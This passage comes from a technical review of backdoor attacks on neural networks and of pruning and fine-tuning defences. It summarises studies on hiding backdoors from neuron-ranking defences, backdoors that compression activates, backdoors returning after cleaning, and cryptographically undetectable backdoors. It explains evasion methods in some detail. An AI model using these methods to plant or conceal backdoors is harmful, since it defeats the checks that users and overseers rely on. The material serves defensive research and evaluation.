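Tan and Shokri's targeted attack shrinks the activations of the backdoor neurons while training the network to keep the signal's effect. This is possible because a neuron's activation can shrink without changing the output if its outgoing weight grows to match. Version A computes the same score if $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ becomes $3000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t/1000)$, but the trigger neuron's gap drops from 1 to 0.001. Any other neuron whose gap exceeds 0.001 now ranks above it. In the DenseNet, the defence cut clean neurons first. Accuracy collapsed and the ASR rose, which Tan and Shokri attribute to the backdoor's signal making up a larger share of what remained.

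The attack chose which neurons to shrink by running the defence on an ordinary backdoored network, where pruning those neurons had removed the backdoor. If the same neurons still carry the backdoor after shrinking, the attack has changed their scores but not their causal role. Pruning them in the disguised network would test this directly. In the last layer, weighting each neuron's response by its outgoing weights would also undo the disguise.

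Tan and Shokri's more general attack aims at every defence that looks for a difference in one hidden layer. A second network learns to tell triggered from clean images by their activations there, and the classifier learns to defeat it. In the ideal case, a triggered image produces activations in that layer just like those of a clean image from the target class. Suppose the two sets of activations have exactly the same distribution, let $z$ be the activations, $m$ a mask that cuts any neurons of the layer, and $C$ the rest of the network. Then

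$$\Pr\big[C(m\odot z)=y_{\text{target}}\mid\text{triggered}\big]=\Pr\big[C(m\odot z)=y_{\text{target}}\mid\text{clean, target class}\big].$$

The left side is the ASR after pruning, and the right side is the accuracy on the target class after the same pruning. They are equal for every mask, so no pruning in that layer can remove the backdoor and still let the network recognise the target class. Version B has the same problem, but here no choice of neurons can avoid it. The equality holds only for pruning in that layer or later ones. Earlier layers must still respond differently to the two kinds of image, because the images themselves differ.

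The real network, a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, came partway to this ideal. Pruning removed its backdoor only once accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing gives 10%. But even in the ideal case, removing the backdoor requires losing only the target class, which is about ten points of accuracy here. The rest of the damage probably comes from the ranking of neurons, which becomes close to arbitrary when the differences it relies on are tiny.

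### One neuron in each layer, or many

Both attacks above target a defence that ranks neurons in a particular way. Grond (Xu et al., 2025) targets the broader assumption that a backdoor produces a few neurons with unusually large weights or responses. Throughout training, it applies a check like CLP's to the network and flattens any channels that stand out, so the backdoor has to form without them. Its trigger is a faint perturbation built from features that push an image towards the target class, and it is added only to correctly labelled training images.

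The comparison includes DFBA, the hand-written backdoor with one neuron per layer, and Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger also uses features of the target class but which is not designed to spread the backdoor. All networks are ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are ASR in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
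| BadNets | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 33.9 |
| Label-consistent | 100 | 93.6 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 33.6 | 38.0 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 |
| DFBA | 100 | 0.03 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 91.7 |

DFBA is a useful control for Grond. Three of the four defences removed it while lowering clean accuracy only from 88.99% to 88.96%. This is about as close as a real network comes to version A, and localization succeeds because the fault is local. The same methods with the same settings find DFBA's concentrated backdoor but miss the one Grond spreads across the network, so Grond's survival can't be explained by the pruning methods being useless in general.

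A backdoor confined to a few neurons can still be hidden, though. DFBA does nothing to disguise its neurons, and a backdoor in one neuron per layer that used the scale tricks of Tan and Shokri might rank much lower. Even DFBA's visibility depends on the layer and the measure used. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images, activations and weights. DFBA stood out under the usual measures, which take the highest value over the layers or use the last convolutional layer, but its trace looked smaller with a different layer and a different way of averaging.

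Against pruning, Narcissus is only about seven points behind Grond, so a trigger made of target-class features may account for most of the gap between Grond and BadNets. The spreading seems to matter more against the five fine-tuning defences, where the average ASR is 93.4% for Grond and 64.2% for Narcissus. An ablation by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this. They planted Grond's trigger in an InceptionNeXt network, a recent convolutional design, with and without the flattening step. The fine-tuning defence FT-SAM cut the ASR to 2.4% without the step but left it at 92.0% with it. CLP left the ASR at about 97% in both cases, so in that network the trigger alone was enough to get past pruning.

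Xu and colleagues also added the flattening step to other researchers' backdoors. The ASR remaining after ANP rose a good deal for BadNets and Blend, but only slightly for WaNet and the input-aware attack. The increase for BadNets and Blend matters for the causal question because the trigger and the resulting misbehaviour stay the same and only the training changes. Whether a patch backdoor sits in a few prominent neurons therefore depends on how a particular network came to implement it, and the misbehaviour itself doesn't require that concentration.

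Xu and colleagues conclude that Grond's backdoor is spread across the whole network, but their direct measurements concern the last stage. There, pruning by TAC reduced clean accuracy, and CLP and FT-SAM changed the weights only slightly, with no neurons standing out. This shows that ranking neurons by response does not reveal a way to prune the backdoor from that stage with little loss of clean accuracy. A search over combinations of neurons, or over feature directions, might still find one.

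In 2018, Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise to a network's weights before fine-tuning, reasoning that enough noise must make any network forget its backdoor. Xu and colleagues tried the noise alone. At the highest level, the backdoor in the Grond network withstood the noise at least as well as the ordinary task did. The ASR was 99.7%, while clean accuracy had dropped from 94.2% to 84.3%, about as much as in a benign network.

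Spreading a backdoor can make it less effective. Tajalli and colleagues, whose team includes two of Grond's designers, measured Grond's ASR before any defence at 92.9% on CIFAR-10 but 58.7% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 60.2% on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs. DFBA reached 100% on all three. The researchers warn that an attack can seem stealthy merely because it barely works, and that an attack that evades a defence may still leave traces. Grond leaves small traces in the weights, but clean-label attacks leave comparatively large ones in the images. Most evaluations of defences would not reveal this, since only 9 of the 183 papers surveyed by Abad and colleagues report how stealthy the tested attacks are.

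### Pruning can fail when nobody designed against it

Some backdoors survive pruning even when the attacker did not plan for it. In *Temporal Poisoning*, for example, pruning quiet neurons in spiking networks left the ASR almost unchanged. The networks process recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness as separate events. The trigger changes the timing of these events but not their number at each pixel. The attacker can only alter correctly labelled training examples and has no access to the weights.

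*Temporal Poisoning* argues that the network has to learn clean-label poison with working neurons, but the same reasoning would apply to BadNets, which also works only through the training data and does produce neurons that respond mainly to the trigger. Clean labels do not seem to be the deciding factor either. In the table above, the label-consistent attack got through fine-pruning almost intact but fell to 0.4% under CLP, while Narcissus, also clean-label, kept more than 94% against three of the four defences. The label-consistent trigger is a small pattern in the corner, whereas the Narcissus trigger draws on what the network already uses to recognise the target class. If that is the relevant difference, a backdoor ends up in working neurons when its trigger resembles something those neurons already detect.

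In the spiking convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, pruning did not lower the ASR at all. Yet a detector that projects the same layer's firing rates onto a single direction flagged every poisoned training example and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean ones. So the trigger shifts that layer's activity along a direction spread across many neurons, and pruning the quiet ones does not remove it. An experimenter would have to remove that direction to learn whether it carries the trigger's effect or only accompanies it. *Temporal Poisoning* applied only the pruning half of fine-pruning, and only to the layer before the output, so pruning other layers might have worked better.

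### Backdoors that compression switches on

The attacks described so far keep a backdoor working after pruning, but pruning can also activate one. Companies often shrink a network to run on small devices such as phones, either by pruning unimportant weights or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, showed that an attacker can build a network that behaves normally at full size but has a working backdoor once someone compresses it. The ASR after compression was above 90% in most settings, and two leading detection methods were unlikely to detect the backdoor before compression.

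Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), reproduced this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Before pruning, its ASR was 0.40%, so a defender would conclude that it had no backdoor. Pruning half of the network raised the ASR to 99.99% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 81.7%.

This contradicts an assumption so basic that defence papers rarely state it, namely that removing parts of a network can only take a backdoor away. A fourth version of the small network shows how it can fail:

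$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(c)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-1.5 .$$

The last neuron cancels the trigger neuron exactly, so a triggered image of another class scores −0.5 and the network labels it correctly. Cutting the cancelling neuron raises the score to 2.5 and activates the backdoor. Both neurons are inactive on clean images and have a TAC of 1, so neither fine-pruning nor TAC can distinguish the harmful neuron from the one that suppresses it. In a real network, many small weights are more likely to do the cancelling, because compression usually removes the smallest weights.

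Quantization involves even smaller changes. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1 and are stored in 8 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, and rounding moves a weight by at most half of that. A neuron with 512 inputs of size 1 can still shift by up to about 2 if all the errors point the same way. No single weight matters much in such a case, so looking for one responsible weight is the wrong approach. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that quantization alone can also bring out harmful behaviour in language models, with no trigger in the input.

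Yang and colleagues applied a range of defences to the full-size networks, compressed the networks, and then measured the attack success rate (ASR), shown here in percent. The two quantization columns show variants of the same attack.

| Defence before compression | Switched on by pruning | Switched on by quantization | Quantization, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
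| Fine-pruning | 83.0 | 84.0 | 8.5 |
| RNP | 7.6 | 0.5 | 80.5 |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pruning-based defenses give inconsistent results. RNP removes one quantization backdoor but leaves most of a similar one intact, which suggests that the filters it selects carry the dormant backdoor only in some networks.

Yang and colleagues' method, logit-margin repulsion, handles all three without finding the neurons responsible. It first identifies the probable target class by making the network unlearn clean images and seeing which class it falls back on. Then it trains the network to keep its outputs for every other class well away from the target, even if the network temporarily stops recognising the target class. Finally, it cuts some connections to the output and teaches the target class again from clean images. This is the easier option that the face-recognition result pointed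 to, with the loss of the target class mostly repaired afterwards. In an ablation on a BadNets model, the retraining stage lowered the ASR from 98.9% to 0.7%, so the cutting can have contributed little to removing that backdoor. Yang and colleagues include the cutting mainly to stop the backdoor from returning. They tested twelve attacks, which did not include Grond.

Tian and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution, testing a model in the form in which people will use it. A causal claim about a neuron needs the same care, because the neuron may play a different role in the compressed network than in the full-size one.

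### Faults that nobody is hiding

Someone who wants to prune away an ordinary fault, such as a network's reliance on photo backgrounds, may object that adaptive attacks don't concern them. No adversary planted decoys around the fault or shrank its activations, so they may argue that the relevant evidence is how well pruning works against backdoors that were not designed to hide.

The objection is correct about the disguises. Decoys are silent neurons that an attacker puts where the defender will look first, and nothing in ordinary training favours putting them there. An attacker has to know a particular defence to shrink exactly the neurons it would cut, and the same is true of a backdoor that stays completely dormant until the network is compressed. A milder effect can occur naturally, however. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary pruning made networks that nobody had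 tampered with easier to fool with small changes to the input.

A backdoor can share neurons with the clean task even if no attacker designed it to. The VGG network that lost most of its accuracy before pruning removed its backdoor had an ordinary patch backdoor, and the attackers of the spiking networks could not change the weights. Li, Yu and Yi pruned single filters in a network trained on ordinary poisoned data and found some that served both the clean task and the backdoor. Redundancy can also arise without an adversary, since GPT-2 small has backup attention heads and nobody trained it to resist pruning. A fault that uses neurons the clean task also needs, or that several sets of neurons can each produce, will be hard to prune away whether or not anyone intended it.

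Without an adversary, we also lose the cases where pruning is easiest. DFBA is easy to prune because a person wrote it into one neuron per layer. BadNets trains the network on a strong, fixed pattern with a consistent false label, which a few neurons can specialise in unusually easily. An unplanned fault usually comes from weaker and more varied regularities in the data. All these experiments used planted backdoors, so applying their results to unplanned faults is an inference, but they give little reason to expect such faults to be concentrated in fewer neurons than BadNets.

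A well-intentioned developer can also create some of the same pressure as an adaptive attacker. Grond's flattening step is in effect a pruning defence that runs during training while the data still reward the backdoor, so the network learns the backdoor in a form that the defence does not catch. The pruning-aware attack similarly relies on a network with few neurons to spare. A developer who repeatedly prunes suspicious neurons and then continues training on data that still contain the flaw is doing much the same thing, and could end up with a fault that is spread out, shared with useful functions and missed by the scoring rule.

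## Re-emergence tests: whether a cleaned model still holds the backdoor

A cleaned model can have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero and still be one small step away from its backdoor. Version D of the small network is an example. Suppose a defence finds version A's trigger neuron and, instead of cutting it, shrinks its outgoing weight from 3 to 0.4:

$$\text{D:}\quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(c) + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 1.5$$

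A triggered image of another class now scores −0.1, so the network labels it correctly, and the scores of clean images are unchanged. The repair is therefore perfect by the usual two measurements. But if the attacker makes the trigger 50% stronger ($t=1.5$), the score rises to 0.1 and the backdoor works again.

The network also relearns the backdoor quickly. If training changes only the trigger neuron's outgoing weight, using one triggered image with the attacker's label, the logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, two steps push the weight past 0.5, above which the original trigger works again. Starting from a weight of 0 takes nine steps, and a network without a trigger neuron would have to learn one first.

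Proper pruning sets both the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron to zero. The gradients for both sets of weights are then zero too, so further training cannot revive the neuron, and a backdoor that returns must run through other parts of the network.

### Retraining a cleaned model for five epochs

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether the cleaning lasted by retuning a cleaned model for five epochs on 1,000 images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Between one and ten of those images carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The rest were clean, to preserve accuracy.

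The table gives the ASR in percent before and after retuning, for ResNet-18 models originally trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The sample-specific attack uses a different faint trigger for each image.

| Model | BadNets | Blend | Sample-specific | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images used | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
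| Cleaned with the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |

Min and colleagues report an average recovery across their settings of about 82% for ANP, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to disturbance, and 85% for feature shift tuning. With the Blend attack, a single triggered image among the thousand raised the pruned model's ASR from 0.3% to 54.9%. FT-SAM did no better than ANP, although it had one of the best removal records on CIFAR-10.

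The first two rows are controls. The never-backdoored model saw the same images and stayed at 8.1% or below, so those images alone cannot account for the 55 to 100% in the rows below. The model cleaned with the true trigger shows that having once had a backdoor does not always make a model easy to re-infect. Min and colleagues fine-tuned it on triggered images with their correct labels, which a real defender could not do, and it resisted retuning about as well as the never-backdoored model.

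Min and colleagues say that a clean model cannot learn the backdoor from this procedure, but that depends on how many backdoored images it uses. They found that ten BadNets images instead of five would raise a clean model's ASR considerably, so they kept the numbers low. The test therefore shows that the cleaned models relearn the backdoor from fewer examples than a clean model needs.

There is an exception for ANP. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the original data, retuning raised a pruned Blend model's attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.8%, which is as low as a clean model's. In the same setting, the rate went back up to 87% for the BadNets model and 48% for the sample-specific one.

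The test also doesn't show whether the backdoor came back through the pruned neurons, which ANP may not have fully disabled, or through neurons that ANP left in place. Retuning with the pruned neurons held at zero would distinguish these two cases.

### Other reasons for fast relearning

A cleaned model might relearn the backdoor quickly because cleaning has made it easier to change in general, even if no trace of the backdoor remains. The natural control is a never-backdoored model that has also been through ANP, which Min and colleagues' comparison does not include. The closest control to this comes from work on language models.

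Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users download and add to a frozen language model. Each adapted layer component had eight internal channels, which they pruned by rules modelled on fine-pruning and ANP. They then merged the pruned adapter into the model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, the ASR of both pruned models had risen from 0% to 100%, while the ASR of the model that had never been backdoored was still 0%.

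After the second epoch, though, the never-backdoored model was also at 100%. The difference between it and the pruned model was visible only during the first epoch, a single pass over five examples. A researcher who measured ASR only after the second epoch would have concluded that pruning had worked as well as possible.

Fu and Gao's remaining controls help explain the one-epoch gap. They randomly rotated or shuffled the poisoned adapter's weights, which kept the adapter's overall size but destroyed its response to the trigger. The rotated adapter relearned no faster than the clean model. Its ASR after one epoch was 0%, and its loss on the poisoned examples was 2.37, against 2.27 for the clean model and 0.40 for an adapter that had been through the researchers' basic projection defence. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter did not slow relearning. The fast relearning is therefore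 explained by what remains of the trigger response, not by the size of the leftover weights.

They also varied how much of the trigger response remained. Their defence removes directions from the adapter one after another, and as the remaining trigger response fell from 58% to 12% of its original size, the ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%. I expect few other explanations would account for this dose-response curve.

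In the small network, a trigger neuron that still fires lets training push its outgoing weight back up. The adapter's gradients are consistent with this. Fu and Gao measured them in all 168 of its components, and the single direction they had erased received on average 3.5% of the gradient, about 31 times its share if the gradient had been random.

One of their side results bears on localization, because the choice of channels hardly mattered in this adapter. Removing two of the eight channels at random lowered the ASR from 60.4% to 5.4%. To bring it to 0%, fine-pruning had to remove four channels and the ANP-style rule two.

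A model can resist relearning a backdoor for reasons other than the backdoor's absence. A harmless adapter, trained on 1,000 ordinary examples, reached only 42% after two epochs, when the bare model was already at 100%. Randomly rotating the adapter's weights removed this resistance, so ordinary training had evidently moved the model in a direction that happened to oppose the poisoned examples. The model that Min and colleagues cleaned with the true trigger may have similar resistance, since it was trained to give correct answers to triggered images. A low ASR after retuning can therefore mean either that nothing of the backdoor is left or that the network has learned to counteract it.

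*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies this kind of test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Models defended with fine-pruning or with CLP, the rule that uses only the weights, regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples. The ASR rose much more slowly with the paper's own defence, OrthoPurify, which removes directions in the weights instead of neurons. The paper concludes that an attacker must rebuild the shortcut from scratch, but it compares the defended models only with an undefended one. A comparison with a never-backdoored model would be needed to show how quickly the ASR rises from scratch.

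### The distance from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain fast relearning by how little the cleaned model has moved. They mix the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the cleaned one, $W_1$,

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,$$

and measure the ASR at each $t$ between 0 and 1. Researchers call this approach linear mode connectivity. If the error stays low all along the line, the two models are in the same "basin", and if it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

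Version D differs from version A in only one weight, which equals $3-2.6t$ along the line between them. The backdoor works when this weight is above 0.5, which happens for every $t$ below about 0.96. Moving 4% of the way back toward A therefore restores it. If the defence had pushed the weight down to −2, restoring the backdoor would require moving halfway back.

The models cleaned with the true trigger resembled this second case. Their ASR stayed at 2% or less until over 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. The ASR of the other cleaned models had risen above 20% by the time the mixture was half and half. All the cleaned models, including those cleaned with the true trigger, were in a single basin but differed in how far into it they were.

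This measurement is less informative than it seems for a model that has only been pruned, because the difference between $W_0$ and $W_1$ is just the weights of the cut neurons. Moving back along the line puts those neurons back at partial strength, so it would be surprising if the backdoor did not return. The result confirms that the cut neurons were needed for the backdoor but gives no information about what the other neurons still hold.

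Path-aware minimization (PAM), the remedy that follows from this account, trains the cleaned model as if it were closer to the backdoored one than it is:

$$\min_{W}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big].$$

The images are either clean or contain a reconstructed trigger, and all have correct labels. The length of the step back is $\rho$. In version D with $\rho=1$, the step raises the trigger weight from 0.4 to 1.4, and the backdoor works again. Training therefore continues until the network gives the right answer even after the step, which requires the weight before the step to be below −0.5.

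On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% after, and lost about two points of clean accuracy. For Blend, a longer step lowered the ASR after retuning, from 33% at $\rho=0.1$ to 10% at 0.3 and 2.7% at 0.5. The reconstructed triggers alone do not explain the improvement, because when Min and colleagues combined them with sharpness-aware training, the ASR after retuning was still at least 92% for all four attacks.

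PAM also shows that a defense can be durable without removing the neurons that detect the trigger. In the small network, it leaves a neuron that detects the trigger as well as before but now lowers the target class's score. The trigger therefore still affects the output, though the attacker can no longer use it as a backdoor.

### Where pruning lasted

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran the retuning test on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. They also included a second pruning defence, RNP, which finds backdoor filters by making the network unlearn its clean task. The table shows the ASR in percent before and after retuning for four of the attacks, and the average over all ten.

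| Defence | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Sample-specific | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.6 → 3.6 | 4.3 → 27.5 | 0.6 → 6.9 | 0.7 → 44.9 | 17.1 → 51.4 |
| RNP | 0.7 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 21.6 | 3.1 → 20.7 | 0.4 → 92.5 | 27.2 → 53.0 |
| SAU | 3.0 → 96.9 | 8.0 → 45.2 | 1.8 → 96.1 | 2.7 → 73.5 | 10.8 → 77.7 |
| PAM | 0.0 → 58.1 | 0.4 → 20.0 | 20.3 → 19.4 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 12.9 → 45.2 |
| BI-BAU | 2.7 → 3.6 | 0.1 → 4.3 | 1.3 → 12.8 | 2.1 → 7.0 | 3.9 → 12.5 |
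| True trigger | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 26.1 | 0.4 → 10.0 |

The averages match Min and colleagues' finding that the effect of pruning usually doesn't last, but the BadNets column doesn't. Min and colleagues saw the ASR return to 100% after ANP, while here it reached only 3.6%. The test was strong enough to bring back a BadNets backdoor, since it did so after SAU.

The two groups probably pruned to different depths. ANP lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.8 points in Min and colleagues' models and by about 4 points in those of Zhu, Wei and colleagues. Min and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the result with the best balance of low ASR and high accuracy, which favours pruning just enough to stop the trigger from working. Heavier pruning would remove more of the neurons that help the backdoor come back. Other differences, such as the starting accuracy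 (94% against 90%), could also contribute.

RNP's result for BadNets is harder to attribute to heavy pruning, since clean accuracy was 90.0% before and 90.2% after, and the backdoor did not return. Together with RNP's earlier 41-neuron cut, this suggests that pruning a small set of neurons can remove a backdoor lastingly, at least for a patch trigger on small images. On the sample-specific attack, RNP also left accuracy intact and had an even lower ASR at first, but the backdoor came back to 92.5%, so the ordinary measurements did not distinguish the two cases beforehand.

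PAM did much worse here than in its designers' tests. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to its reconstructed triggers, which they expect to be poor when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. That can hardly explain the result for BadNets, whose trigger is a plain patch and where PAM went from 0% to 58.1%. They nonetheless describe PAM as robust against BadNets. Cleaning with the true trigger did not always keep the backdoor from returning either. Against Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, models cleaned this way went from 2.6% back to 70.8%.

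BI-BAU, their own method, did best among the defences that a real defender could use. It is based on a condition they derived from research on how networks forget old tasks. To erase the backdoor and little else, clean-up training should act along the direction in which the backdoor changed the weights, and at right angles to the clean task. BI-BAU generates altered images that push the network's features in roughly that direction, then trains the network to label them correctly. It doesn't identify which neurons cause the backdoor, and it lowered average clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%.

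### Traces in the activations

Retuning measures what a model can relearn. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked instead for the backdoor inside the cleaned model, using a score they call the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). It takes three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, pick out the neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC).
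2. Run triggered images through the backdoored model, the cleaned model and a never-backdoored one, record what those neurons do, and compare each model's record with that of the backdoored model. The comparison uses centered kernel alignment, which is high when the same pairs of images look alike in both records.
3. Rescale the similarities so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the never-backdoored one 0, and average over the layers.

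If $S_l$ is the similarity to the backdoored model in layer $l$, and there are $N$ layers, then

$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(\text{cleaned})-S_l(\text{never backdoored})}{1-S_l(\text{never backdoored})}.$$

A layer in which the never-backdoored model has a similarity of 0.4 and the cleaned one 0.85 contributes 0.75.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the coefficient stayed high in cleaned models whose ASR was near zero. It was highest after feature shift tuning, which resets the network's final layer and so mostly cuts the connection between the backdoor neurons and the output. For most attacks, models with a higher coefficient were also easier to attack again with an altered trigger.

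The coefficient inherits the weakness of TAC, which measures a neuron's response to the trigger but not its effect on the output. In version D the trigger neuron responds exactly as it did in version A, so the coefficient would indicate that the backdoor is fully present, even if the outgoing weight were 0 or −2. Centered kernel alignment is also unaffected by overall scale, so a defence that shrank all the suspected neurons' activations to a hundredth of their size would not change the score.

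A low coefficient isn't good evidence that the backdoor is gone either. SAU and FT-SAM had relatively low coefficients, and in the two retuning studies their backdoors came back at average rates of roughly 78% and 87%. The coefficient does show that most of these defences leave the detection of the trigger in place and change what happens downstream of it. Zhu, Liang and Wu's six defences did not include pruning, and a pruned model's coefficient would partly reflect how many high-TAC neurons the defence had cut.

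### Altered triggers

Version D also fails against a slightly stronger trigger. Four groups tested real cleaned models for this weakness. Each used an automated search that makes small changes to triggered images until the cleaned model gives the attacker's label again.

Pruned models were vulnerable to altered triggers, though less uniformly than retuned models. In tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, these triggers raised the average ASR from 17% to 45% after ANP and from 27% to 45% after RNP, compared with 1.5% for models cleaned with the true trigger. The ASR of the BadNets models again stayed low, at 2.4% after ANP and 0.9% after RNP. Dunnett and colleagues tested their invertible masks in the same way and kept the ASR below 50% in half of the cases, which was about as good as FT-SAM and slightly worse than SAU.

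Zhu, Liang and Wu measured the following average ASRs, in percent, for the six defences that don't use pruning, over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The altered triggers could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range. Some searches for these triggers could use the model's weights, and others could use only its outputs.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered, weights known | Altered, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
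| Neural Cleanse (reconstructs the trigger) | 57.2 | 97.6 | 71.6 |
| Neural attention distillation | 29.0 | 97.2 | 54.0 |
| i-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Feature shift tuning | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.0 | 57.0 |

The last row makes the others much weaker evidence that the backdoor remains. Small, well-chosen changes to an image can fool almost any network, and here they fooled a network without a backdoor 85% of the time. When the search could use only a model's outputs, three of the six cleaned models were harder to fool than the clean one. The gap between cleaned and clean models is clearer on Tiny ImageNet. When the search could use the weights, altered triggers succeeded on 71% of images in cleaned models and 40% in clean ones.

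Zhu, Liang and Wu reply that the altered trigger, unlike a general-purpose perturbation, works through the same internal activity as the original backdoor. They add that a search succeeds sooner when it starts from the original trigger. This is evidence that the old pathway is involved, but some of the similarity is unavoidable because the altered image still contains most of the original trigger.

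Min and colleagues ran into the same problem, as the perturbations from their first search also fooled clean models. They then penalised any change that also fooled the model cleaned with the true trigger. The resulting perturbations barely affected clean models but raised the ASR of the cleaned models by 66 points on average. Perturbations found for one defence also worked on models cleaned by others, at an average rate of 32%. The remaining effect is therefore specific to models that have had the backdoor, and different defences seem to leave some of the same residue.

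Dunnett and colleagues also checked which labels the images received. SAU was the best at keeping altered triggers from producing the attacker's label, but it restored the correct label hardly more often than FT-SAM or the invertible masks did. In many of those images, the trigger evidently still disturbed the network even though it no longer produced the attacker's label.

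## Theory: how well a backdoor can hide in a network's weights

Cryptographers have found that a backdoor in some simple networks need not leave any trace that a good enough test could find, even if the defender can read every weight. Scoring rules and retuning tests assume that a backdoor does leave such a trace.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can run the honest training procedure or a second procedure that returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the decision on any application by altering it very slightly.

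Suppose a tester receives one classifier, with all its weights and the training data, but does not know which procedure produced it. The tester's algorithm $D$ outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "honest". If $\tilde h$ is a backdoored classifier and $h$ an honest one, the algorithm's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big| .$$

A test that flags 90% of backdoored classifiers and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.8, and one that flags 30% of each has none. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the advantage of every efficient algorithm shrinks towards zero as the network grows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A tester with unlimited time might still find the backdoor, just as it could break most encryption.

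### The theorem

The main white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer of cosine neurons:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The training procedure draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and fits only the outgoing weights $w_i$. For any data distribution and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect and whose trigger changes at most about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of the $d$ input numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The attacker can use the prescribed data and algorithm and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

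A second result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, which compare the neurons' average output with a threshold. The trigger can push the answer in only one direction. The proof relies on the conjecture that it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

These networks are trained without most of the steps in ordinary training, which also adjusts the hidden weights by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

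### From detection to localization

The cosine network has no small group of backdoor neurons. The trigger almost exactly negates every hidden neuron's output. Suppose three neurons contribute 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4 to the score of a clean input, for a total of 0.9. With the trigger, they contribute −0.7, 0.2 and −0.4, and the score is −0.9. If a defender prunes the first neuron, the clean score is 0.2 and the triggered score is −0.2, so the trigger still reverses the answer. The same happens whichever neurons the defender prunes, as long as some remain. The backdoor depends on a secret direction that the incoming weights of all the neurons share.

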